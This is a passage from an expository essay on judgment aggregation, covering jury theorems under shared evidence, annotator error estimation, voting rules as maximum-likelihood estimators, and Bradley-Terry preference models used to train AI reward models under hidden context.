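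They also make a more general objection, which applies whenever jurors share evidence, even if nobody copies anyone. Over the whole range of cases a jury might face, jurors are probably right more often than not, so the competence assumption is plausible. But their votes aren't independent. If one juror gets a case wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, which makes it more likely that the others got it wrong too.

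Independence is more plausible if we hold fixed the evidence and anything else that affects several jurors at once, such as a hot courtroom. The jurors then differ only in their own attention and reasoning, which may well be independent. But competence now has to hold for each particular body of evidence, and sometimes it won't. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security camera. Most jurors will get that case wrong, and adding jurors will make a wrong verdict more certain. The theorem requires competence and independence under the same description of the situation, but one description makes competence plausible and another makes independence plausible.

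Suppose the evidence is helpful in 75 percent of cases, where each juror is right with probability 0.7, and misleading in the other 25 percent, where each juror is right with probability 0.3. Each juror is still right 60 percent of the time overall.

| Voters | Correct majority, independent votes | Correct majority, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
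| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 75% |

We also can't tell from the vote count which cases are misleading. With 101 jurors, we should expect about 71 votes for the correct verdict in a helpful case and about 71 for the wrong verdict in a misleading one.

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the competence assumption with a weaker one, which they call *tendency to competence*. A voter's accuracy may fall below one half on some problems, but it must exceed one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. The example satisfies this, since an accuracy of 0.7 is three times as common as an accuracy of 0.3. If votes are also independent once the evidence is fixed, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability no longer approaches certainty. It approaches the probability that the evidence is helpful, plus half the probability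 that it points neither way.

The same seems to apply to labelling. Extra annotators reduce error, but they make the wrong label look more certain on items that mislead most people.

Another reply is that judges could each collect new evidence instead of all interpreting the same evidence. If a hundred doctors each run their own test on a patient, the hundredth test adds information that a hundredth reading of the first test would not. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that something about the patient's body might make all the tests unreliable. The reply also doesn't help much when the only evidence is one text that everyone reads.

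Dietrich and Spiekermann also mention an argument that systematic incompetence is unstable because people who discover they are usually wrong can do better by reversing all their answers. That may be a good reason to expect competence over a wide range of questions. But it doesn't apply to the case of the man on the security camera, because jurors who are misled can't tell that his case is one of the misleading ones.

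In the classical theorem, discussion among voters looks harmful because it makes their votes depend on one another. In the repaired version, the shared evidence is already part of the problem, and discussion can make each voter more accurate by exposing them to facts and arguments they had missed. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore regard discussion as ideally beneficial. In practice, the benefit presumably depends on what voters learn from one another, since sometimes they learn only what the others think.

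### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this by asking 144 people factual questions and then letting them revise their estimates. Some saw the average of other people's answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw none.

When people saw others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group didn't become more accurate. As the range of estimates narrowed, the truth tended to end up near its edge, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider. People also became more confident as their estimates converged.

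Suppose, for example, that the true answer to a question is 35, and five people guess 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They see the average, 60, and each moves halfway towards it, to 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The average is still 25 too high, and the range of guesses no longer includes the true answer. Yet anyone who treats the revised guesses as five independent measurements will calculate a standard error of about 7, half the 14 or so that the original guesses gave, even though the evidence hasn't improved.

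Social influence doesn't always make an average less accurate. Because earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the effect depends on the combination of how concentrated influence is in a few people and how the initial estimates are distributed. Dataset makers can prevent annotators from copying each other by having them work separately, but the annotators may still make the same errors if they rely on the same evidence.

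### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If some judges are more accurate than others, it would be useful to know which, but we can't count each judge's mistakes without knowing the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the judges' error rates and the true answers together. They applied it to medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient and nobody knows the true answer.

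Their method looks for the error rates that make the observed answers most probable, assuming that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. It alternates between estimating the true answers from the error rates and estimating the error rates from those estimated answers.

Suppose judges A, B and C label 100 texts as harmful or harmless. All three agree on 45 texts. A disagrees with the other two on 13, B on 21, and C on 21. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that half of the texts are harmful and that each judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts. The full method instead estimates the share of harmful texts and each judge's rate of each kind of mistake.

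1. Start by treating the majority label as correct. A departs from it 13 times and B and C 21 times each, so their accuracies are 0.87, 0.79 and 0.79.
2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each text. Where A stands alone, the odds that A is right are (0.87/0.13) × (0.21/0.79)², or about 0.47 to 1, which is a probability of 32 percent. Where all three agree, the probability that they are right is 99 percent.
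3. Recalculate the accuracies, counting probabilities in place of whole correct answers. A now gets 0.32 of a correct answer for each of the 13 texts, and the others get 0.68. This gives accuracies of about 0.85 for A and 0.74 for B and C.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the second round, the probability that A is right when B and C both disagree with A rises to 41 percent. It passes 50 percent in the seventh round and settles at 62 percent, with estimated accuracies of 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B and C. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", started from the majority's answers but ends up favouring A on all 13 texts where A stands alone.

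This result comes from how often each pair of judges agrees. A agrees with B and with C on 66 texts each, but B and C agree on only 58. If errors are independent, the judge who agrees more with the others must be more accurate. An accuracy of 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B and C produces exactly these rates. For example, B and C agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.7) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3), which happens 58 percent of the time.

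But accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 would fit the data equally well, because they would produce the same pattern of agreement. Every "harmful" label would then more probably belong to a harmless text. The method finds the first solution because we started it from the majority label. Starting there builds in the assumption, which Condorcet stated openly, that judges are right more often than wrong.

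Independence matters just as much. Suppose the same judges label ten new texts. They all call four harmful and four harmless. The other two are satirical. A and B read them literally and label them harmful, while C recognizes the satire and labels them harmless. If C is right about all ten, A and B have each mislabelled the same two of the six harmless texts.

Dawid and Skene's method, applied to these ten texts, gives the opposite result. It estimates that six texts are harmful, that A and B are perfect, and that C misses a third of the harmful texts. If errors are assumed to be independent, the labels are about 46 times as probable under this explanation as under the true one, because independent judges would rarely make the same mistakes on the same texts. A and B made the same mistakes here because they both read satire literally. More texts of the same kind would make the wrong explanation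 look even better, and weighting judges by their estimated error rates would reduce C's influence on the next dataset.

Dataset makers can guard against this by including some satirical texts whose correct labels they know from another source. This check works only if a correct label exists. If A and B understood the jokes and think that such jokes do harm, there may be no such source, and C's estimated error rate of one third would only measure how often C disagrees with them.

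## Votes and comparisons as noisy reports of a true ranking

Dawid and Skene looked for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. This approach, called *maximum likelihood*, also works when people rank several options or choose between two. We assume that the options have a correct order and that each ballot is an imperfect copy of it. The best estimate is then the order that makes the observed ballots most probable.

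In an example from Young (1994), *Optimal Group Decisions*, a hundred people vote on two policies, each voter is right 60 percent of the time, and the result is 55 to 45. The voters made 45 mistakes if the majority is right and 55 if the minority is right. Each of the ten extra mistakes makes the result less probable by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the result is about 58 times (1.5¹⁰) as probable if the majority is right as it is if the minority is right.

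This calculation only makes sense if one policy really is better. Young distinguishes a "rationalist" view, on which people disagree because they misjudge the merits of the options, from a "relativist" view, on which they disagree because their values differ and a vote should find a fair compromise. He thinks the rationalist view fits many ordinary decisions, because people often share an aim and disagree only about how to achieve it. A clear case is EteRNA, an online game that Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) describe in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*. Players vote on designs for RNA molecules, and a laboratory then makes a few of them and tests whether they fold into a stable shape.

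### Kemeny's rule

With more than two options, we need a *noise model*, which gives the probability of each ballot for any given true ranking. Condorcet assumed that a voter puts any two options in the right order with probability *p*, which is above one half and the same for every pair. He also assumed that each judgment is independent of the voter's other judgments and of everyone else's.

As Grossi points out, these assumptions conflict with the requirement that each ballot be a ranking, because a voter could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One solution is to suppose that a voter whose judgments form such a circle starts again, and keeps trying until they form a ranking. This gives the *Mallows model*:

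P(ballot | true ranking) = φᵈ / *Z*, where φ = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Here *d* is the *Kendall tau distance*, the number of pairs that are in different orders on the ballot and in the true ranking. *Z* makes the probabilities of all possible ballots add up to 1 and is the same whichever ranking is true.

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the true ranking is A, B, C, with the best option first. Then each extra pair in the wrong order multiplies a ballot's probability by φ = 3/7. About 43 percent of voters will submit the true ranking, 19 percent will swap A and B, and 19 percent will swap B and C. The two ballots with two wrong pairs will get about 8 percent each, and about 3 percent of voters will reverse the whole order.

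We can now find the ranking that makes a set of ballots most probable.

1. Because voters are independent, the probability of all *n* ballots is the product of their separate probabilities.
2. Multiplying powers of φ adds their exponents, so the product is φᴰ/*Z*ⁿ, where *D* is the total number of pairwise disagreements between the ballots and the supposed true ranking.
3. Since φ is less than 1, the product is largest when *D* is smallest.

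The best estimate is therefore the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, and choosing it is known as *Kemeny's rule*. The rule gives the same answer for any *p* between one half and 1, and it works even when majority preferences form a cycle. Condorcet had worked out the case of three options. Two centuries later, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) showed that the same reasoning leads to Kemeny's rule for any number of options.

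John Kemeny had proposed the rule in 1959 for a different reason. He treated the voters' opinions as data and wanted the ranking that best represents them, but left open whether this should be a mean or a median. Young argues for the median, which minimizes the total distance to the ballots, because the mean gives too much weight to extreme ballots. The median is also the maximum likelihood ranking. So people can use Kemeny's rule without believing in a true ranking, and can regard the result as a compromise between different values.

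### Five ballots and two winners

Suppose three people rank A first, B second and C third, and two people rank B first, C second and A third. If we treat all six possible rankings as equally likely beforehand, the Mallows model gives these probabilities after the vote:

| True ranking | Disagreements with the ballots | Probability if *p* = 0.7 | Probability if *p* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 61.1% | 29.4% |
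| B, A, C | 5 | 26.2% | 24.1% |
| B, C, A | 6 | 11.2% | 19.7% |
| A, C, B | 9 | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| C, B, A | 11 | 0.2% | 7.2% |

Kemeny's rule chooses A, B, C, so A wins.

The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. A gets two points from each of three voters and none from the other two, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of three voters and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. C gets 2, so B wins.

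The Borda count is also a maximum-likelihood estimate, but under a different noise model. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012, first presented in 2005) provides this model, which concerns only which option is best. With three options, a ballot that ranks the best option first is twice as probable as a ballot that ranks it second, and four times as probable as a ballot that ranks it last.

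If A is best, three voters put the best option first and two put it last, so the probability of the ballots is proportional to 4³ × 1², or 64. If B is best, three voters put the best option second and two put it first, which gives 2³ × 4², or 128, so the ballots are twice as probable as they are if A is best. If C is best, the figure is 4. These numbers are 2⁶, 2⁷ and 2², and the exponents are the Borda scores, so the option with the highest Borda score is always the best estimate.

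We can't tell from the five ballots which noise model to use. We would need to know how people make mistakes, which we can study only with options whose true order we can learn in some other way. For example, if a laboratory had tested three RNA designs, we could count how often players had ranked the best one second or last.

Condorcet thought the Borda count was simply wrong. If C withdrew, A would beat B by three votes to two, so B wins only because of where voters rank C, and Condorcet objected that comparisons with C are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. Whether they are irrelevant also depends on the noise model. The two voters who prefer B rank A last, below C, and under Conitzer and Sandholm's model, last place is stronger evidence against A than second place would be. C's position is therefore relevant if people make mistakes in the way that model assumes.

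Even someone who accepts the Mallows model may have reason to choose B. When *p* is 0.55, the most probable ranking is still A, B, C. But B comes first in two other rankings that are not much less probable, so the chance that B is best is about 44 percent, compared with 40 percent for A. The only other ranking with A first puts C above B, which all five voters disagree with. If *p* is above about 0.59, A is more likely to be best.

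Young makes this point against Condorcet, who had claimed that an option with a majority over every other option is the one most likely to be best. Procaccia and colleagues extend Young's result to choosing several options, such as RNA designs for a laboratory to test. When *p* is close enough to one half, choosing the options with the highest Borda scores gives the set most likely to include the best one. In their experiments, this method also did well at more realistic noise levels.

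The right rule therefore depends on what we want to find as well as on how voters err. We can make the aim explicit by stating how bad each mistake would be and choosing the outcome with the lowest expected loss. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, design voting rules this way. They show that their rule for Condorcet's model differs from Kemeny's even as the number of ballots grows without limit.

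Collecting more ballots may not help either. Suppose ten thousand people vote in the same proportions as the original five. Under the Mallows model, A is now almost certainly best unless *p* is extremely close to one half. Under Conitzer and Sandholm's model, the ballots are 2²⁰⁰⁰ times as probable if B is best as they are if A is best.

These ballots are strong evidence that both models are wrong. Under either model, all six rankings should appear in a vote this large. Under the Mallows model with A, B, C as the true ranking, B, A, C should also be more common than B, C, A, but nobody submitted B, A, C. The voters look much more like two groups with different opinions than one group making mistakes, though we could not learn this from the winner alone.

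An analyst with the whole set of ballots can compare several noise models and keep the one that best predicts ballots left out of the fitting. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) mention this remedy in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* but think it may not go far enough. They warn that assuming a ground truth may itself be fundamentally flawed where people legitimately disagree, for example in AI alignment.

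### Which voting rules can be estimates

Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common voting rules are maximum-likelihood estimates under some noise model. They required votes to be independent given the truth, and every voter to have the same probability of making any given mistake.

If voters' mistakes don't have to be independent, every rule qualifies. For any rule, we can assume the mistakes are correlated in a way that only ever produces ballots on which the rule gives the right answer. This is true even of a rule that elects the option ranked last on the most ballots.

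With independence, only some rules qualify:

| Rule | How it chooses | Can estimate a true winner | Can estimate a true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | Most points | Yes | Yes |
| Veto | Fewest last places | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places | No | Yes |
| Bucklin | Counts first places, then adds second places and so on, until an option has a majority | No | No |
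| Copeland | Most pairwise contests won, minus those lost | No | No |
| Maximin | Best result in its worst pairwise contest | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts pairwise results from the most supported down, skipping any that contradict earlier ones | No | No |

To show that a voting rule is not a maximum-likelihood rule, Conitzer and Sandholm look for two groups of voters who get the same outcome separately but a different one when their ballots are combined. This can't happen under a maximum-likelihood rule. If an outcome makes each group's ballots most probable, it also makes the combined ballots most probable, because the probabilities of independent groups multiply.

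Their example for the single transferable vote has two groups of 13 voters. In one group, six put B first, four put A first and three put C first. C is eliminated, its three supporters' votes go to A, their second choice, and A beats B by seven to six. The other group votes the same way with B and C swapped, so A wins again. But when both groups vote together, A has eight first places and B and C have nine each, so A is eliminated first.

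The single transferable vote still passes the test for rankings. One group's ranking is A, B, C and the other's is A, C, B, so there is no shared ranking for the combined vote to contradict. Conitzer and Sandholm also construct a noise model under which the single transferable vote gives the most likely ranking.

Copeland's rule or ranked pairs may still be a good way to reach a compromise. But anyone who claims that either rule's result is the most likely to be true has to explain how voters' mistakes depend on one another, or why some voters make different mistakes from others.

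Showing that a voting rule gives a maximum-likelihood estimate is only weak support for using it, because the noise model may be implausible. Plurality, for example, gives such an estimate under a model in which voters who don't rank the best option first are as likely to rank it last as second. That would be odd if voters know anything about the options beyond their favourites. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable their noise models are, and suggest changing the unreasonable ones to see what rules result.

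A reasonable noise model also doesn't protect the estimate from ballots that don't fit it. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, warn that a single outlying ballot can usually seriously damage a maximum-likelihood estimate. Their method for the Mallows model still finds approximately the right ranking when almost a tenth of the ballots are arbitrary or dishonest, provided the rest are noisy copies of one central ranking.

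Berker and colleagues try to avoid noise models. Their method splits the voters into two groups at random, applies each candidate rule to both groups, and picks the rule whose two rankings agree most on average across splits. It considers only rules that treat all options alike, because a rule that always returned the same ranking would agree perfectly on every split. In experiments with artificial ballots from known noise models, the method picked the maximum-likelihood rule when it could. But agreement between the two groups measures a kind of reliability, so it doesn't rule out a mistake that most voters share.

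### Thurstone and Bradley–Terry

People who produce training data for AI systems mostly compare two answers at a time. The Mallows model doesn't suit this work very well, because it makes a choice between two nearly equal answers as easy as a choice between a good answer and gibberish. In the usual models of pairwise comparison, people choose more consistently when the items differ more in quality.

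The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published one such model in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it. Impressions of item A vary around a fixed value *v*(A), following a normal distribution, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, impressions of different items are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. The difference between two impressions then has a standard deviation of σ√2, so

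P(A preferred to B) = Φ((*v*(A) − *v*(B)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model has the same structure but uses a logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*(A) − *v*(B))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their values. The same rule follows from Thurstone's account if the impressions have a Gumbel distribution, which is somewhat lopsided, instead of a normal one.

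The two models usually make similar predictions. Suppose people prefer A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C are each about 0.847. The gap between A and C is therefore about 1.69, and people should prefer A to C 84.5 percent of the time. Thurstone's model gives 85.3 percent. It would take thousands of comparisons to tell the two models apart.

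If people preferred A to C only 60 percent of the time, both models would be wrong, because no three values on a single scale could produce those percentages. Someone who never asked people to compare A and C would not discover this error.

Developers normally fit reward models by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. A neural network supplies the value of each answer, and training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, −ln P(the judge's choice), averaged over all comparisons. If judges choose A over B 70 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.69 when the two values are equal and 0.73 when A's value is higher by 2. It is lowest, at 0.61, when A's value is higher by 0.85.

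The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The gap between two scores depends on how consistently people choose one answer over the other, which may have little to do with how much better that answer is. If two answers differ only in one glaring spelling mistake, judges might choose the correct spelling 99 percent of the time, which gives a gap of 4.6. If one answer contains much safer medical advice but many judges don't notice, it might win 70 percent of the time, which gives a gap of only 0.85.

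We can also fit the Bradley–Terry model to the fifteen pairwise choices in the five ballots. At the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. When every pair is compared equally often, as here, the option with the most wins therefore gets the highest value. An option's number of wins is its Borda score, so B comes first again. Under the fitted values, people prefer B to A 58 percent of the time, although only two of the five voters ranked B above A.

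### Why a person might choose differently next time

In Thurstone's model, someone who sees the same pair twice may choose differently because momentary impressions vary, even though the underlying values and the person's knowledge, opinions and reading of the question stay the same. Bradley and Terry's formula doesn't require this explanation, only that each pair has a fixed probability and that each choice is independent of the others.

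Thurstone first modeled one person making many judgments, then extended the model to many people making one judgment each. The extension adds the assumption that impressions of an item are normally distributed across the group as well as within one person. Data for reward models are usually of the second kind, since few judges see the same pair twice.

Suppose a hundred judges each compare the same pair of answers once, and 70 choose A. Every judge may be wavering, with a 70 percent chance of choosing A on any occasion, or 70 of them may always choose A and 30 always choose B. The best-fitting gap is 0.85 either way, and we can't tell which explanation is right from one vote per judge. We could find out by asking the same judges again, if they had forgotten their first votes. We should expect about 42 of them to switch if they are all wavering, since the chance of choosing A once and B once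 is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, and none to switch if their preferences are settled.

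## What comparisons recover when people value different things

A 70 to 30 vote for answer A over answer B gives the same fitted gap whether the judges waver or are firmly divided, but the distinction matters when choosing which answer to give people. If the judges are alike and merely waver, A is better for all of them. If they are firmly divided, A is better on average only if the 70 gain more from it in total than the 30 lose, and the votes don't show how much anyone gains or loses.

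### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the judge's identity, the standard the judge applied, a fact only the judge knew, and the momentary variation in Thurstone's model. The term covers both noise and settled disagreement because a model given only the answers and the votes can't separate them.

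Their main example is a company whose AI assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they prefer answers with or without information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of usefulness from reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units.

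The mean effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so including the information helps users on average. But if everyone votes for the answer that suits them, 80 percent of comparisons favor the answer without it. The Bradley–Terry fit scores that answer ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than the one with the information. The votes would be the same if low-income students gained 1,000 units instead of 10.

### What the standard fit ranks by

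With two options, the majority's choice gets the higher score. With more, the fit ranks them by Borda count, provided all pairs are equally likely to be compared. This happened with the five ballots, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it for any mixture of people. At the best fit, each option's expected wins still equal its actual wins, and an option with a higher score has more expected wins. The option that wins more often must therefore have the higher score.

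The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every option any score, so a real reward model's ranking will match the Borda order only approximately.

A student who ranks the grant information first adds the same amount to its Borda score whether they find it mildly interesting or the grant pays for their college. The Borda count therefore tends to give less weight to people with extreme preferences than an average of utilities does.

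Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda scores and mean utilities rank options in the same order if people's deviations from the mean utility are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option (with a mild condition on its shape). If A has a higher mean than B, A then beats any third option at least as often as B does, and it beats B more than half the time, so its Borda score is higher. Thurstone's simplest model meets these conditions, but the college example doesn't, because leaving out the grant information is worth 0 to everyone, while including it is worth −1 to some people and 10 to others.

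The orders can also differ when no majority ever outvotes a minority with more at stake, as in this example from the same paper:

| Option | Utility | Mean utility | Average share of votes against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

In every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher mean. A beats B and C 60 to 40 each. B loses to A but beats C 90 to 10, and that large win gives B the highest score.

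### Two populations that vote alike

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover mean utility from comparisons in general, even with unlimited comparisons, so replacing the Bradley–Terry fit would not solve the problem. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its mean is 1. In another population, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its mean is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so a method that receives only their votes must return the same ranking for both, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one of them.

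This proof assumes that people always vote for what they prefer. If people choose less consistently when they care less, as in the Bradley–Terry model, their votes contain some information about how much they care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under any continuous model of how people choose, anonymous comparisons still don't contain enough information to identify the order of mean utilities.

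The college example shows why. Suppose each student follows their own Bradley–Terry model. High-income students, who lose 1 unit, now choose the answer with the grant information 27 percent of the time, and low-income students choose it 99.995 percent of the time. The answer gets 41.5 percent of the votes overall, the same share it would get if all students were alike and each lost 0.34 units from seeing it. Yet the mean effect is +1.2 units when the students differ and −0.34 when they are alike.

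High-income students' wavering shows that they only mildly dislike the information, and it raises the information's share of choices from 20 to 41.5 percent. But a student who gained only 5 units from the information would already choose it 99.3 percent of the time, so doubling the gain to 10 units adds less than one percentage point.

### How much average utility a method can lose

An impossibility proof does not show how much utility is lost when a ranking is wrong. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's *distortion*. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the highest achievable average utility.

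They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that the log-odds of a person choosing A over B are β times A's utility minus B's. A higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, someone whose utilities for two options are 1 and 0 chooses the first 99.3 percent of the time.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

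(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The proof uses a population rather like the college students. Suppose that a fifth of people give one special option a utility of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else gives the special option 0 and all others 0.1. At β = 5, the minority picks the special option 99.3 percent of the time and the majority picks it 38 percent of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. All other pairs split evenly too, because nobody prefers either option. With a slight adjustment to the size of the minority, the votes look like coin tosses throughout, and no method can find the special option except by luck. Yet its average utility is 0.2, and that of every other option is 0.08.

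As β falls towards zero, this bound falls to 1, which means no loss. When people waver a lot, vote shares are almost proportional to differences in average utility. Classical test theory treats this wavering as error, but here it is the only source of information about how strongly people feel, so perfectly consistent judges would provide none.

The standard fit's guarantee is worse than the best possible one. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can reach roughly β when β is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves an upper bound close to that, about 5.1 at β = 5. At that level of consistency, the Borda winner therefore has at least about a fifth of the highest achievable average utility. The bounds also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

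In RLHF, developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and this can make the loss much larger. Suppose people compare three answers, again with β = 5:

| Answer | Utility to 97% of people | Utility to 3% of people | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | |

C is clearly best on average, but suppose the starting model almost never produces it, so the limit on training effectively leaves only A and B to choose from. A beats B in 71 percent of direct comparisons. But if C appears in the comparison data two hundred times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend mostly on how they do against C. B does slightly better than A against C, so training favours B, even though its average utility is less than a sixth of A's. Gölz and colleagues use examples of this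 kind to show that distortion can grow exponentially with β. They leave open how large the distortion can get when the comparison data match what the starting model produces.

The paper also analyses *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a mix of answers that would win or tie a vote against any other mix the limit allows, without scoring individual answers. The method would choose A here. Its distortion equals the lower bound for all methods, so no method can have a better guarantee, but it still couldn't find the special option in the earlier example.

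### How the choice of comparisons affects the ranking

We can't infer from these worst cases how much average utility real training loses. But B overtook A because the ranking depends on which pairs people compare, and that dependence is not confined to extreme populations.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain where this dependence comes from. If some set of scores reproduces every vote share, fitting the model recovers those scores no matter how often each pair occurs. Otherwise, it gives the closest Bradley–Terry model, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. Generally, no set of scores reproduces the vote shares of a mixture of groups, even if each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model.

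Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups. One group gives three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest mean utility, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. When the third answer makes up 2 percent of the answers sampled for comparison, the fit ranks the second answer highest. At 4 percent, it ranks the first answer highest. More votes would not change this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

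They then looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each possible answer and calculated the Borda rankings that would result from different ways of sampling the answers. The ranking could change in 306 questions (20 percent), and the top answer could change in 136. In half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Nobody made these comparisons, and the result depends on the model that turns survey answers into utilities. The results suggest that sampling can change the ranking but usually doesn't.

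### Whether average utility is the right target

The case against the Borda count so far assumes that we want the average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues are cautious about this assumption, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda as favouring options that are widely acceptable over options with strong support, which many people would consider an advantage in a compromise.

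In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries. One group gives long, medium and short summaries utilities of 4, 1 and 0. Another gives them 0, 1 and 4, and the third gives them 0, 1 and 0. The mean utility is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but the model fitted to the groups' comparisons ranks medium first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". One could defend the ranking by pointing out that a medium summary has some utility for every group, while a long one has none for two of them.

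But comparisons don't show who is worst off. Adding 5 to all of one group's utilities would not change any of its choices, so its votes don't show whether it has nothing or is quite content when it gets its least favourite summary. Such a change can alter the ranking from a rule that protects whoever is worst off, but not the ranking from a rule that compares averages. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, among rules that score each option using only people's utilities for that option, only weighted averages give rankings that never change in this way. They see no general reason to weight people unequally.

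The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the earlier vote with five ballots, B beat A by 7 points to 6. If the three people who preferred A had falsely ranked B last, A would have won with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B. An annotator who understood how the scores were fitted could do the same by voting against a strong rival to their favorite whenever it appeared.

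### Detecting hidden context

Whatever the target, a developer would like to know whether a dataset contains much hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2023. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores, described in the simpler version by a predicted mean and variance. To find the share of variation in scores that the answers explain, they divide the variance of the means across answers by that variance plus the average variance within answers.

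They applied the test to HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. The explained share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both together. In a version that spreads probability over ten fixed scores, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The test therefore reacts when a dataset mixes two standards, but the researchers had made the conflict sharper than in the original data. Most harmlessness comparisons began with requests designed to provoke harmful answers, so a model could guess the standard from the request. To prevent this, the researchers used another language model, GPT-3.5, to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label only 63 percent of the time when it applied the same standard, so the relabelling presumably also added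 some noise.

The same comparisons give 0.89 or 0.63 depending on the assumed shape of the distribution. Both versions also treat the scores of two answers as independent. That is unrealistic if the hidden context is the judge, since someone who dislikes long answers will mark down both answers when both are long. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) allows for such correlations and proves that pairwise comparisons then can't identify the means and covariances of the scores, but choices of the best of three answers can.

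A low explained share also doesn't show what kind of hidden context is present. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), anonymous votes between two options can't distinguish people who hold opposing preferences from people who have no strict preference and choose only because they must. Letting people abstain helps distinguish the two groups, but improving the estimator doesn't.

### Models with a term for each judge

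If one score per answer is too simple, a model can include terms for individual judges. The effect of these terms depends on what they represent.

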